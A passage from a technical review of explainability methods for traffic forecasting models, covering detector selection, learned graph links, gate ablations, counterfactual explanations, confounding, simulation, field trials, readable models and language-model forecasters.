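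It would be wrong to conclude that a control centre could switch off 95% of its detectors. In their 2025 follow-up, García-Sigüenza and colleagues trained a model to select which detectors to keep while it learned to forecast, and compared its selection with a random one. The errors below are in vehicles per five minutes, except those for the Bay Area, which are in miles per hour.

| Network | All detectors | 5% chosen by the model | 5% chosen at random |
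|---|---|---|---|
| PeMSD4 | 19.43 | 23.74 | 24.72 |
| PeMSD7 | 20.74 | 30.48 | 31.71 |
| PeMSD8 | 16.00 | 23.68 | 25.83 |
| Bay Area | 1.66 | 2.46 | 2.71 |

Dropping 95% of the detectors raised the error by 22% to 48%. The detectors the model selected did better than a random set on every network, but only by 4% to 9%. Many different sets of detectors would evidently do nearly as well.

The choice of detectors also varied between training runs. In the Bay Area, the model kept 19 of the 325 detectors in each of ten runs. Only one detector was kept every time, and 14 were kept in at least half of the runs. That is far more agreement than chance would produce, and in the run that the researchers mapped, several of the chosen detectors were close together at freeway junctions. But a traffic manager who saw a map from only one run couldn't tell which detectors the model chose consistently and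 which it chose by accident.

### Links that change with traffic

Neural relational inference works out the links between detectors from their readings instead of taking them from a road map. *Neural Relational Inference for Interacting Systems* (Kipf and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method, and *Unboxing the graph* (Tygesen, Pereira and Rodrigues, 2022; journal version 2023) adapted it to transport. An encoder network takes the recent readings of every pair of detectors and gives each possible link a probability. The model then selects links at random according to these probabilities, and a decoder uses the resulting graph to make the forecast.

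Training balances the forecast error against a penalty for departing from an initial assumption about the links. If q is the probability that the encoder gives a link and p is the assumed one, the penalty for that link is:

q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

In one version, each link had an assumed 10% chance of existing. Giving a link a probability of 0.1 then adds no penalty, while giving it 0.8 adds a penalty of about 1.36. The encoder should therefore assign a high probability only where the link improves the forecast enough to outweigh the penalty.

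For the Bay Area detectors, the method gave congested places more incoming links. When one detector on Freeway 85 was in a queue on a Saturday morning, its strongest incoming links came from three detectors about 12 minutes' drive away, all in heavier congestion. Tygesen and colleagues suggest that readings from adjacent detectors would soon be out of date in an hour-long forecast. In a case with free-flowing traffic, the strong links all came from the same freeway. Both patterns are plausible, but examples from single moments are not a systematic test.

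The method assumes that the true pattern of influence gives the most accurate forecasts, but in the Bay Area results different patterns gave similar accuracy. One hour ahead, the average error was 1.78 mph with inferred links, 1.80 with every detector linked to every other, 1.84 with links based on distance and 1.93 with no links. Fifteen minutes ahead, all four errors were between 1.02 and 1.05 mph. A map of the links therefore explains only a small part of these forecasts' accuracy, and most of the rest comes from each detector's own history.

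A second dataset, of taxi trips in Manhattan, shows that the links also reflect how the model was trained. Busy zones received more information than quiet ones, and the model used fewer links at weekends. Tygesen and colleagues attribute this to the training loss, which gives more weight to errors where the numbers are large. A cluster of arrows around a busy area may therefore mean that errors there count for more in training, not that the area depends unusually heavily on its surroundings.

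### A gate that measures the neighbours' share

None of these maps comes with an independent measurement to check it against. Li and colleagues looked for one in the traffic itself. In their trunk-road model, ρ is the neighbours' share of a road's updated state. In the original design, it was a fixed number for each set of links. The researchers replaced it with a gate, a small network g that calculates a new value for every detector and interval:

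ρ = σ( g(neighbours' combined state, own state) )

The function σ keeps ρ between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.4, 40% of the updated state comes from the neighbours, but they don't necessarily account for 40% of the forecast. For instance, if the road and its neighbours have the same state, mixing them changes nothing at any value of ρ.

The researchers compared the gate with measured flow at four times on a Monday and four on a Sunday in November 2019. Detectors with heavier flow tended to have higher gate values at all eight times, with rank correlations from 0.46 to 0.86. (A rank correlation of 1 means the two orderings match exactly.) As a check, they compared the gate with distance from central London, and the correlation stayed between -0.19 and 0.19.

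This is better evidence than a map that looks sensible, but Li and colleagues acknowledge a weakness. The gate's inputs include the road's own hidden state, which already contains its recent flow, so the gate could follow flow even if the model does not depend more on neighbours at busy places.

The gate also follows traffic less closely from hour to hour than from place to place. The average gate for the 9:44 am forecast was 0.390 on Monday and 0.376 on Sunday, which fits the heavier weekday peak. But it was higher for the 3:44 am forecast (0.385) than for the 3:44 pm one (0.378), although far more vehicles use the roads by day. A traffic manager watching the map would see differences of a few hundredths, and the busier period would not always have the higher gate.

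### Closing the gates

Li and colleagues then made the model pay for using its neighbours, by adding the average gate value to the training loss:

loss = forecast error + λ × average gate value

They trained it with sixteen values of λ, from 0 to 10,000. The table shows results for three of them and for a model with no graph layers. Flow errors are in vehicles per hour and speed errors are in miles per hour.

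| Model | Flow error | Speed error | Encoder gate | Decoder gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 124.3 | 1.550 | 0.386 | 0.325 |
| λ = 0.1 | 118.1 | 1.564 | 0.004 | 0.089 |
| λ = 1 | 118.3 | 1.569 | 0.005 | 0.008 |
| No graph layers | 127.8 | 1.578 | – | – |

A mild penalty reduced the flow error by about 5%, while the speed error rose slightly. With a strong penalty (λ = 10,000), both errors were much higher, at 145.5 for flow and 1.706 for speed. The penalty brought real improvement only with half-hourly and hourly data, not with 15-minute or three-hour intervals.

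The encoder's gate probably closed first because of how the penalty is averaged. The encoder uses its gate for twelve intervals and the decoder for one, so twelve of every thirteen values in the average belong to the encoder. Closing that gate was therefore the easiest way to reduce the penalty, and the fact that it closed first doesn't necessarily mean that the decoder's graph layer is more important.

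Closing both gates also differs from removing both layers. With λ = 1, the model took less than 1% of its state from neighbours, yet its flow error was 9.5 vehicles per hour lower than without graph layers. Li and colleagues think the gates had already shaped the rest of the network while they were open early in training. They didn't test this, for example by keeping the gates shut from the start.

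### Removing the layers

Ablation means removing part of a model and retraining it to see what the part contributed. Li and colleagues did this for data at four time intervals, always forecasting one interval ahead. They repeated it with a clipped gate, which replaces σ with a straight line cut off at 0 and 1. The table gives the flow errors in vehicles per hour.

| Gate and graph layers | 15 min | 30 min | 60 min | 180 min |
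|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original gate, both layers | 113.1 | 124.3 | 141.7 | 161.0 |
| Original gate, decoder layer only | 118.3 | 118.3 | 136.1 | 159.6 |
| Original gate, encoder layer only | 110.4 | 117.8 | 131.8 | not run |
| Clipped gate, both layers | 111.0 | 116.0 | 148.0 | 159.6 |
| Clipped gate, decoder layer only | 113.1 | 119.9 | 152.7 | 162.9 |
| Clipped gate, encoder layer only | 113.4 | 120.5 | 133.4 | 163.2 |
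| No graph layers | 117.5 | 127.8 | 137.4 | 169.8 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the two layers are largely redundant. This fits the 30-minute results with the original gate, where one layer was enough, but not other parts of the table. At 15 minutes, the model with only the decoder layer is slightly worse than the one with no graph layers. At 60 minutes, the model with no graph layers is better than the one with both, by 4.3 vehicles per hour with the original gate and 10.6 with the clipped one. A vendor could use the 60-minute results to argue that an hourly forecast is better without information from neighbouring roads.

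The clipped gate also reverses the 30-minute result, so that keeping both layers gives the lowest error, 116.0 vehicles per hour. Changing the gate's formula shifted the two-layer model's error by 8.3, more than removing either layer did.

Differences of this size may be partly noise, because the researchers trained each configuration only once, from the same random starting point, and stopped before the error had settled. Over the last five checks of a run, the validation error typically had a standard deviation of about 4.2 vehicles per hour, so Li and colleagues disregard differences below about 4. That threshold is lenient, because if two runs fluctuate independently by 4.2, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 6, as large as the apparent gain from removing a layer at 30 minutes.

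The effect of the mild penalty has somewhat better support. The five models with λ between 0.03 and 10 had flow errors between 118 and 120.1, while the seven with λ at 0.005 or below had errors between 123.5 and 125.4. But these twelve runs also shared a starting point, so their results are not independent.

The gate and the ablation can disagree because they measure different things. A gate shows how much a trained model uses data from neighbouring roads, and its value can closely track traffic. It can't show whether other parts of the model would compensate if that pathway in the model were missing. The same is true of attention weights and any other reading taken without retraining the model. A high value on a busy road is a reason to look at that road, but it doesn't prove that the model needs the layer, link or detector.

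A control centre that wants to simplify its model should therefore retrain it without the part it wants to remove, several times from different starting points. If the standard deviation between runs is about 4.2 vehicles per hour, ten runs of each version would reduce the standard error of the difference to about 1.9. This can be worth the effort, since removing the encoder's graph layer cut the training time for 30-minute predictions from 121 minutes to about 56.

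## Counterfactual explanations and what-if questions

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the inputs that would have made the model give a different forecast. For example, a forecast of 50 km/h might have been 70 km/h if upstream flow had been 500 vehicles per hour lower, or if it hadn't been raining. A counterfactual search starts with the forecast someone wants and looks for inputs that would produce it, whereas a sensitivity test changes an input and measures the effect on the forecast.

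In the STEP survey, control centres asked for what-if answers, which estimate the outcome of a scenario that the user has already chosen. *Learning Marked Temporal Point Process Explanations based on Counterfactual and Factual Reasoning* (2025), a study of models for sequences of events, calls such estimates counterfactual predictions. A counterfactual explanation, by contrast, has to find the scenario. Of the two scenarios found here, a traffic manager could bring about only the first.

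### Searching for a counterfactual

Many different inputs can produce the same forecast, so the search needs a way to choose among them. Wang and colleagues (2025) used four aims in their study of traffic in Thousand Oaks. Here x is the actual inputs and x′ is the changed ones, and a lower number is better on each aim.

- Validity is the gap between the new forecast and the target: o₁ = |f(x′) − target|.
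- Proximity is the total size of the changes: o₂ = Σ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|.
- Sparsity is the number of inputs that change: o₃ = the count of inputs for which x′ᵢ differs from xᵢ.
- Plausibility is the average distance between x′ and the three most similar records in the data: o₄ = (d₁ + d₂ + d₃) / 3.

The same four criteria appear in *What-If Explanations Over Time* (Schlegel and Seidl, 2026), a survey of counterfactual methods for models that classify time series.

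Proximity combines changes measured in different units, so the analyst first has to put them on a common scale. In the table for the invented example, a change of 300 vehicles per hour, a change of 5 km/h and a change in the weather each count as one unit. The target is 70 km/h. The table omits plausibility because it depends on past records.

| Change to today's inputs | New forecast (km/h) | Gap to target | Size of change | Inputs changed |
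|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain stops | 70 | 0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Flow falls by 500 | 70 | 0 | 1.7 | 1 |
| Flow falls by 250 | 60 | 10 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Flow falls by 250 and current speed rises by 10 | 70 | 0 | 2.8 | 2 |

One candidate beats another if it is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. The end of the rain beats both the 500-vehicle reduction and the combined change. It doesn't beat the 250-vehicle reduction, which misses the target but is a smaller change. The candidates that nothing else beats form the set of trade-off solutions, or Pareto set. Here, that set excludes the only change a manager could make that would reach the target. If the analyst holds the weather fixed in the software, the 500-vehicle reduction joins the set.

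For a real model, there are far too many possible changes to list, so Wang and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which makes small random changes to a group of candidates, keeps the best trade-offs and repeats the process. To choose one solution from the final set, they divided the score for each aim by its largest value and added the results with weights of 1 for validity, 0.6 for plausibility and 0.2 each for proximity and sparsity. Different weights could lead to a different explanation for the same forecast.

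Users can restrict the search in two ways. Hard constraints fix some inputs or limit their range. Soft constraints make unwanted changes more expensive by altering the proximity aim. If E is the group of inputs that the user would prefer to keep, the new version is:

o₂′ = Σ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| over inputs outside E + λ × Σ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| over inputs in E

A large λ discourages changes to E without forbidding them. To favour an increase in an input, the study replaces |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| in the second sum with xᵢ − x′ᵢ. This penalises decreases, but every increase also lowers the total, so the search may raise that input further than the target requires.

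### The Thousand Oaks study

Wang and colleagues' model combines graph layers with a gated recurrent unit and uses data from January 2019. In the main experiment, they picked one segment of a suburban road where the model forecast an average speed of 30.1 km/h between 9:00 and 10:00 on a Thursday, and set a target of 56 km/h. The search could change three features along that road: the number of lanes, the speed limit and the number of nearby businesses and facilities (restaurants, car parks, petrol stations and charging stations).

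The chosen counterfactual changed 32 features to raise the forecast to 54.7 km/h. The speed limit rose from 72 to about 106 km/h (45 to 66 mph), and most of the other changes added businesses. Traffic managers need explanations they can read at a glance, and this one would be too long. The low weight on sparsity probably contributed to its length.

The researchers then tried the same target on an urban road and a highway. The urban forecast rose, but the highway forecast hardly moved. The researchers suggest that highway speeds depend mainly on recent traffic and on how many vehicles are arriving, neither of which the search could change. This explanation is reasonable, but a random search can also miss a solution that exists.

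They also checked the forecasts for the rest of the network, which the four aims ignore. The suburban counterfactual lowered the forecast elsewhere by at most 6.9 km/h, but the urban one lowered it by up to 21.3 km/h. A control centre would not want to speed up one road by slowing down its neighbours, so it could add a fifth aim that penalises any forecast that falls:

o₅ = Σ max(0, old forecast − new forecast), summed over all other segments

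Planners deal with lanes, speed limits and businesses. A traffic manager can change a displayed speed limit or close a lane, but the model received only each road's fixed speed limit and lane count. Wang and colleagues leave counterfactuals for time-varying inputs, such as recent speeds, to future research. Those would be closer to control-room work, but most forecasting models have no input for a diversion, a ramp meter or a signal plan. The search can then show that less upstream flow would help, but not which measure would reduce that flow.

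### From the model to the road

A counterfactual has perfect fidelity in one sense, because the model does give the new forecast for the new inputs, but the real road might not respond in the same way. On the suburban road, the counterfactuals added businesses at every time of day that the researchers tested. The likely reason, according to Wang and colleagues, is that suburban roads in residential areas may have more businesses nearby and lighter traffic, while busy through routes have fewer businesses. Adding businesses therefore makes a road's inputs resemble those of a quiet residential road. In reality, a new restaurant would not reduce the through traffic and might attract more.

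This is an example of confounding, in which a third factor influences both the input and the outcome. The next table shows 200 invented roads on which businesses have no effect on speed.

| Type of road | Speed (km/h) | Roads with many businesses | Roads with few businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 50 | 80 | 20 |
| Through route | 30 | 20 | 80 |
| Average speed of the group | – | 46 | 34 |

A model that sees only the number of businesses would forecast 12 km/h more for a road that has many. Those forecasts are as accurate as they can be with that input, but building businesses would change nothing. Causal researchers write E(Y | X = x) for the average outcome where X happens to be x, and E(Y | do(X = x)) for the average outcome if someone sets X to x. When Z is the only confounder, the second can be worked out from the data:

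E(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(z) × E(Y | X = x, Z = z), summed over the values of Z

Half of the invented roads are quiet, so the average speed is 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 30 = 40 km/h whether there are many businesses or few, and the effect of businesses on speed is zero. The calculation works only if Z covers every confounder and the data include Z.

The speed limit has the same problem. It is fixed for each road in the study's data, so the model could learn its effect only from differences between roads, and roads with high limits are usually wider and straighter. *Street design and driving behavior* (2025) makes a more careful comparison. To estimate how a 30 km/h limit affects speeds, it matches each 30 km/h street segment with the five 50 km/h segments most similar in layout and surroundings.

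Wang and colleagues trained models with and without the contextual features, which also include weather and time. Adding these features cut the average error by only 0.4 km/h, yet changing three of them moved the suburban forecast by almost 25 km/h. Such a strong response to features that did little to improve accuracy is another reason to doubt that the size of the response is right.

### Past interventions in the data

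Traffic records also contain the effects of what managers did at the time. Control centres lower speed limits when traffic is heavy, so low limits and slow traffic appear together in the data. A model trained on the displayed limits could learn that low limits are associated with congestion, and a counterfactual search might then wrongly suggest raising the limit to reduce it.

Successful interventions can also distort later forecasts if the model is retrained on their results. Suppose a centre diverts 500 vehicles per hour every time the invented model forecasts 50 km/h, and traffic then runs at 70. The records now pair rain and an upstream flow of 4,000 with a speed of 70. After retraining on enough of these records, the model would forecast 70 km/h for the same conditions. A manager who saw that forecast would have no reason to divert anyone, and the speed would drop to 50, because the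 forecast was right only while the diversions continued. Recording every intervention and including it as a model input would help, but not if the centre always intervened in such conditions, because the data would then contain no cases without a diversion.

*Performative Prediction* (2023) describes traffic predictions as potentially self-negating, because drivers who hear that a route is quiet switch to it and make it busier. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) points out that these reactions then enter the data for the next version of the model.

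### Side effects of an action

A counterfactual changes some inputs and holds the others fixed, but an action on the road can change several inputs at once. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, illustrate this with a bank that approves a loan if salary plus five times savings reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 falls short by $25,000, so the counterfactual is a salary of $100,000. But if people save 30% of what they earn, a raise to $85,000 also adds $3,000 to savings, which is enough for approval because 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000.

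The same can happen with a diversion. If the current speed on the invented road rises by 3 km/h for every 100 vehicles per hour diverted, diverting about 290 vehicles per hour would be enough to reach 70 km/h, rather than the 500 in the counterfactual. But if the diverted vehicles rejoined the road at the next junction and slowed traffic, even 500 might not be enough.

Karimi and colleagues prove that acting on a counterfactual is generally guaranteed to work only if the changed inputs do not affect other inputs. Traffic readings rarely meet this condition. A second paper, *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020), shows that no method can guarantee the result without the true equations that link the inputs, and proposes choosing actions with a high probability of success. A traffic manager would then see a range of possible speeds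 after a diversion instead of a single figure.

### Traffic simulation

A traffic simulator answers a what-if question by calculating how vehicles would move after an action. *Stochastic Prediction Equilibrium for Dynamic Traffic Assignment* (2024) describes the two main parts of one family of such models: physical rules for how traffic moves and queues form, and behavioural rules for how drivers choose routes. An analyst can run the same starting conditions twice, once with the action and once without, and subtract:

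effect of the action = traffic with the action − traffic without it

A simulator can run the same traffic situation twice, changing only the traffic manager's action, so no other difference confounds the comparison. This comparison is impossible on a real road, because only one of the two futures happens.

A simulator's answer is still only as accurate as its rules. Suppose the centre puts a diversion message on a sign upstream of the invented road, where 4,000 vehicles pass per hour. If 5% of drivers follow it, flow falls by 200 vehicles per hour and the forecast speed becomes 58 km/h. If 20% do, flow falls by 800 and the forecast becomes 82 km/h. The forecasting model has no information about how many drivers will comply, and a simulator uses whatever compliance rate its users have entered, ideally one based on earlier diversions.

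*Action-Conditioned Spatio-Temporal Forecasting* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses simulation to train forecasting models for what-if questions. The researchers simulated road networks from Hangzhou, with 16 junctions, and New York, with 196. They ran the simulations in pairs, where one run held a single junction at a chosen signal phase for a while and the other didn't. Their model forecasts traffic without this action, then adds a separate forecast of the change the action causes. They tested on junctions where no action had taken place during training.

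When the action changed the number of vehicles by at least four, the new model's error was lower than the best existing forecaster's, by 17% in Hangzhou and 46% in New York. Over the whole New York network, the error was only about 3% lower, because a change at one junction leaves most of a network as it was. A model's overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well it answers what-if questions. The benchmark covers one type of action at one junction at a time, and the "correct" answers come from the simulator, so the results don't show how real drivers would respond.

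Better forecasts don't always lead to better control either. In *When better traffic forecasts fail to improve signal control* (2026), feeding more accurate forecasts into signal control did not shorten queues. One reason the paper gives is that forecast error is averaged over all places and times, while the losses that matter for control are concentrated at bottlenecks and other critical points.

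A centre can also check counterfactuals in a simulator before anyone sees them. In *From Explanations to Interventions*, Yu and Ha (2026) did this with six changes to medical treatment that a model had predicted would lead to a patient's survival. Five of the six led to survival in a separate simulator. Six cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but testing the changes only on the original model would have missed the one failure.

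### Causal forecasting models

Some researchers instead try to estimate causal effects from real traffic records. *CASTANET* (Kitahara, Shirakami et al., 2026) forecasts queue lengths on 2,032 road segments in central Tokyo with and without a traffic accident. Simply adding an accident marker to a model's inputs confounds the estimated effect, because accidents are more common in certain places and conditions, some of which would cause queues anyway.

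The model first condenses recent traffic, earlier accidents and the road layout into a list of numbers. A second network is trained to detect from this list whether an accident is happening now, and training adjusts the list to make that difficult while keeping it useful for forecasting queues. The model then adds a marker, 1 if there is an accident now and 0 if not, and forecasts the queues. Changing the marker from 1 to 0 gives a forecast for the same road without the accident.

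The typical error in predicting queue length one hour ahead was 41.8 metres, 4% lower than the best existing model's 43.6. After accidents, the error was 160 metres, compared with 178 for the best alternative, which was the same model trained without the second network's influence. Forecasts after accidents therefore improved by 10% but are still far off.

The difference between the forecasts with and without the accident could show a traffic manager how much of a queue is due to the accident, and so how much clearing it quickly might help. But nobody can check the no-accident forecast, because the accident happened, and that forecast depends on the assumption that the model's inputs include everything that affects both accidents and queues. The inputs that Kitahara and colleagues list don't include weather, and rain can both cause accidents and slow traffic. They plan to test how much the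 results depend on such assumptions.

Other work has the same limit. *DoFlow* (2025), a method for forecasting time series under interventions, loses its guarantees if there are unrecorded confounders. In *teLLMe Why (Ain't Nothing but a Jam)*, Li and Ortiz (2026) present a tool that uses dashcam data to answer questions such as how rain would change traffic density. The tool lists its assumptions next to each estimate, and Li and Ortiz recommend using it to generate hypotheses, not to make definitive causal claims.

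The word "causal" can also mean something weaker. *Structure-Guided Spatiotemporal Attention Graph Neural Network for Traffic Flow Prediction* describes an earlier model, STGC-GNNs, which bases its links on Granger causality instead of distance. Road A Granger-causes road B if A's past readings improve forecasts for B beyond what B's own past readings provide. A rainstorm that reaches one zone before another could create such a link between them, but if the zones are unconnected, a diversion in the first would do nothing for the second.

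### Field trials

Only a trial on the road includes real drivers, faulty detectors and everything else that a model leaves out. According to Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), the team behind the speed limit system on Interstate 24 near Nashville first trained the software in a simulator, assuming that only 5% of drivers would obey the signs. They then ran it on live data without letting it change any signs, before putting it in control of them in March 2024.

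The road had used variable limits under an earlier set of rules since June 2023, so the team compared crashes in the year before that month and the year after. The figures below are crashes per month. "Active" means that the system was showing a reduced limit or, in the year before it existed, would have shown one.

| Period | Active | Inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year before | 18.4 | 23.6 | 42.0 |
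| Year after | 15.8 | 26.5 | 42.3 |

Crashes fell by 14% when the system was active and rose by 12% when it wasn't. The total hardly changed, although traffic grew by 6.6%. Zhang and colleagues take the rise in inactive periods to mean that crashes would have increased in all periods without the system, but they call the results preliminary. The comparison supports a benefit but can't establish it, because other things may have changed between the two years and the analysis doesn't include a similar road without the system.

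Switching a measure on and off on randomly chosen days would give stronger evidence, because weather and demand would differ between the two groups of days only by chance. Withholding queue warnings for a trial would be hard to justify. A diversion message that saves a few minutes is a better candidate. The trial would also measure what share of drivers follow the message, and a traffic centre could enter that share in its simulator.

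## Forecasting models that explain themselves

Self-explaining models are meant to be understandable without attribution, sensitivity tests or counterfactuals, which explain a black box from outside. Some are simple or structured enough for a person to follow the calculation, so the explanation is faithful, although it may be long and the forecast may be less accurate. Others are language models, which can generate written reasons with their forecasts. These explanations are easy to read but may have little to do with how the model arrived at the forecast.

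### Models that people can read

| Model | What a traffic manager can read off it | Where readability fails |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | How much each reading adds to the forecast | Weights on related readings offset one another |
| Small decision tree | The yes-or-no questions that led to the forecast | Each extra level can double the number of outcomes |
| Additive model | One curve for each input | Inputs that interact need charts of their own |
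| Nearest past days | The days on which the forecast rests | With many inputs, no past day is similar in every way |
| Network with traffic-flow equations | Whether the forecast obeys a known traffic rule | The network's weights remain unreadable |

Linear regression can be harder to read than it looks. Suppose an invented model forecasts speed from a detector's last two readings:

f = 10 + 1.5 × latest − 0.6 × previous

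The minus sign seems to mean that faster traffic five minutes ago makes the road slower now. Rearranging the formula shows what the model really does:

f = 10 + 0.9 × latest + 0.6 × (latest − previous)

The forecast starts from the latest speed and continues the recent trend. If speed has dropped from 90 to 80 km/h, the forecast is 10 + 72 − 6 = 76 km/h. With twelve readings from each of several detectors, the formula can rarely be rearranged so simply.

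A decision tree with three levels of questions, such as "is upstream flow above 3,500?", has at most eight outcomes, while one with ten levels can have 1,024. A manager could still follow the ten answers behind one forecast, but nobody could take in the whole tree. A random forest averages many trees, so even a single forecast has no short chain of reasons.

Additive models give each input its own curve and add up the results. The explainable boosting machine, which *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) describes as a "glass-box" model, builds these curves from many small trees. A version with pairs of inputs has the form:

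f = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A pair term suits the invented motorway model, in which rain matters only when flow is heavy. The model reaches today's 50 km/h by starting with 90 for current speed, then subtracting 20 for heavy flow and another 20 for heavy flow in rain. Without the pair term, it would give rain the same effect at every level of flow. But 20 inputs form 190 pairs, so the training software keeps only the most important ones.

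A curve can be easy to read but show a relationship no expert would accept. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) proposes training the most accurate additive model first, then letting experts remove or add terms, even if accuracy falls. Traffic managers could likewise remove a term whose curve shows speed rising as a queue grows.

Nearest-neighbour methods forecast traffic by averaging what happened after the most similar past cases. A manager could look up those days and notice, for instance, that two of them had a football match. Some newer versions are harder to inspect. *Nearest Neighbor Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (2025) finds 50 similar cases by comparing a neural network's internal representations, then blends their outcomes with a deep model's forecast. Fifty cases are too many to check during a shift, and they account for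 only part of the final forecast.

Physics-constrained networks add a traffic rule to the training loss. With the conservation rule from the Utrecht pilot's flow model, the loss could be:

loss = forecast error + λ × average of (∂k/∂t + ∂q/∂x)²

The penalty discourages forecasts in which vehicles appear or vanish between junctions, but it doesn't forbid them. A manager learns that a low forecast is physically reasonable, but not why it is low. *Physics-informed deep operator network for traffic state estimation* (2025) applies this general approach to estimating speeds. It measures success by average error, which can't show whether the network is easier to understand.

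### The accuracy of simple models

In 2020, Manibardo and colleagues compared 16 methods on a year of data from ten locations in each of four places: traffic flow in Madrid and on California freeways, and speed in New York and on Seattle freeways. Every model used the last five readings from one location to forecast the same location one to four steps ahead, or up to an hour in Madrid and 20 minutes elsewhere. To avoid putting any method at a disadvantage through poor tuning, they tried 30 settings for each method that had settings to tune.

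The five deep models scored about the same as most of the ensembles, which combine many decision trees, and neither group was clearly better in a statistical comparison. Simpler methods, including linear regression, nearest neighbours and a single tree, were slightly less accurate. Even repeating the latest reading worked well for the shortest forecasts.

This result gives limited support for readable models, because the ensembles that matched deep learning are black boxes too. Manibardo and colleagues also deliberately chose a simple task, with no data from neighbouring roads, which limited the main advantage of the deep models.

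More recent comparisons cover whole road networks. In *A Critical Audit of Spatiotemporal Forecasting Benchmark Datasets and Models*, Martin, Heilig and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate linear model to each detector, using its last twelve readings, and then added the time of day as an input. The table compares these models with published results for Graph WaveNet, a widely used graph network. Errors are averages over the next hour, in miles per hour for Los Angeles and the Bay Area and in vehicles per five minutes for the other datasets.

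| Network | Linear | Linear with time of day | Graph WaveNet | Linear plus Graph WaveNet correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 4.10 | 3.75 | 3.03 | 3.06 |
| Bay Area | 2.25 | 2.07 | 1.59 | 1.60 |
| PeMS03 | 21.60 | 17.08 | 14.59 | 14.38 |
| PeMS04 | 27.79 | 22.01 | 18.80 | 18.46 |
| PeMS07 | 31.54 | 24.52 | 20.44 | 20.21 |
| PeMS08 | 22.42 | 17.90 | 14.67 | 13.95 |

Adding the time of day cut the linear model's error by more than 20% on the four flow datasets. Its errors were still 17% to 30% higher than Graph WaveNet's. In Los Angeles, the difference is 0.7 mph, which would rarely change a decision on an ordinary afternoon. It could be much larger when a queue is approaching from the next junction, because these linear models use no readings from other detectors.

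The last column shows a compromise in which a linear model makes the first forecast and Graph WaveNet adds a correction. This loses no accuracy on the flow data and almost none on the speed data. A display could show both parts, for example "70 km/h from recent speeds and the time of day, minus 15 for other conditions". The manager can follow nearly the whole forecast when the correction is small, and can at least see how much the linear model leaves unexplained when the correction is large.

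Even a historical average can come fairly close to the accuracy of more complex models. In *Choosing models for network-wide freeway speed estimation and forecasting* (2026), graph models forecasting the next hour on road sections with sensors had a typical error of 5.08 to 5.22 mph, compared with 6.08 mph for a historical average and 7.67 mph for repeating the last reading. On sections without sensors, the best models were only 6% better than the historical average. "This road usually runs at 55 mph at this time" is about as clear as an explanation can be, but a forecast based only on past averages can't respond to a crash.

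The choice therefore depends on how a centre would use the forecasts. A readable model is probably good enough for routine peaks. For incidents, the centre should compare the models' errors during past incidents, not their average errors. It should also test them on data from its own roads. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* warns that researchers who keep testing on the same few highway networks risk tuning their models to those networks.

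### xTP-LLM, a forecast with reasons in words

In *Towards Explainable Traffic Flow Prediction with Large Language Models*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced xTP-LLM, an early language model built to forecast traffic and explain its forecasts. They trained it on hourly flows from 1,000 detectors in the Los Angeles and San Francisco areas in 2018 and tested it on flows from 2019.

First, software turns the data for each detector into text. The text lists the last twelve hourly flows, the date, any holiday, the weather and the kind of area (such as residential or commercial). It also includes general facts about traffic and questions that prompt the model to consider, for example, whether the hours ahead include a peak.

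The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 2, a general language model with 7 billion weights, which means that they continued its training on this task. To save computing, they used a technique called LoRA, which leaves the original weights W₀ unchanged and learns a small adjustment:

W = W₀ + α × B × A

B and A are narrow tables of numbers. For a weight table of 4,096 by 4,096, the version in xTP-LLM trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Training rewarded the model for producing the correct flows for the next twelve hours, but not for giving correct explanations.

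At first, the explanations often failed to match the forecasts. To fix this, the researchers added two or three examples to the prompt. ChatGPT wrote these from the true flows, and their explanations agreed with their numbers. The examples made the new explanations more consistent with the forecasts, but an explanation can agree with a forecast without describing how the model made it.

The average error was 21.91, compared with 26.84 for Graph WaveNet, the best of nine other models. Much of this lead may come from the extra information in the text. Without the date, weather, area and added guidance, the error rose to 49.49, higher than for any of the nine. Hourly flow forecasts up to twelve hours ahead are also of limited use for deciding what to put on a sign in the next few minutes.

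Guo and colleagues presented four cases to show the quality of the explanations, which ChatGPT had shortened. All four mention the weather. In one, rain might cause congestion and a midday peak, while in another, rain on Christmas Day might keep people at home. Both are plausible, which is a problem because a language model can find a reason for rain to increase or reduce traffic. In a separate test on the whole model, adding the weather to the bare flow data cut the error by 4.5%, while adding the date cut it by 37.6%. Weather may have mattered more in these four cases, but the researchers didn't check.

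They did try two what-if questions. Adding a nearby accident to the text lowered one hourly forecast from 530 to 430 vehicles, and adding a sandstorm lowered another from 532 to 352. The forecasts respond to the text, but it is unknown whether they change by the right amount, because neither event happened and the traffic dataset had no accident records.

### Later language-model forecasters

*CrossTrafficLLM* (Du, Shao and colleagues, 2026) forecasts speeds on 1,260 road segments in Beijing and generates a report of closures, roadworks and accidents. Using past reports as an input reduced the error of forecasts an hour ahead by 2.5%. The researchers scored the generated reports mainly by how many short runs of words they shared with the real ones. On one such measure, their model scored 71.58 out of 100 and the next best model scored 56.29.

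Word overlap is a poor measure of explanation quality. A long closure appears in successive reports, so a model scores highly by repeating it. In one example, the model reported a closure on a road that only had construction work. This changes few words but is a serious error for a manager planning a diversion. The reports also list events without showing which of them affected the forecast.

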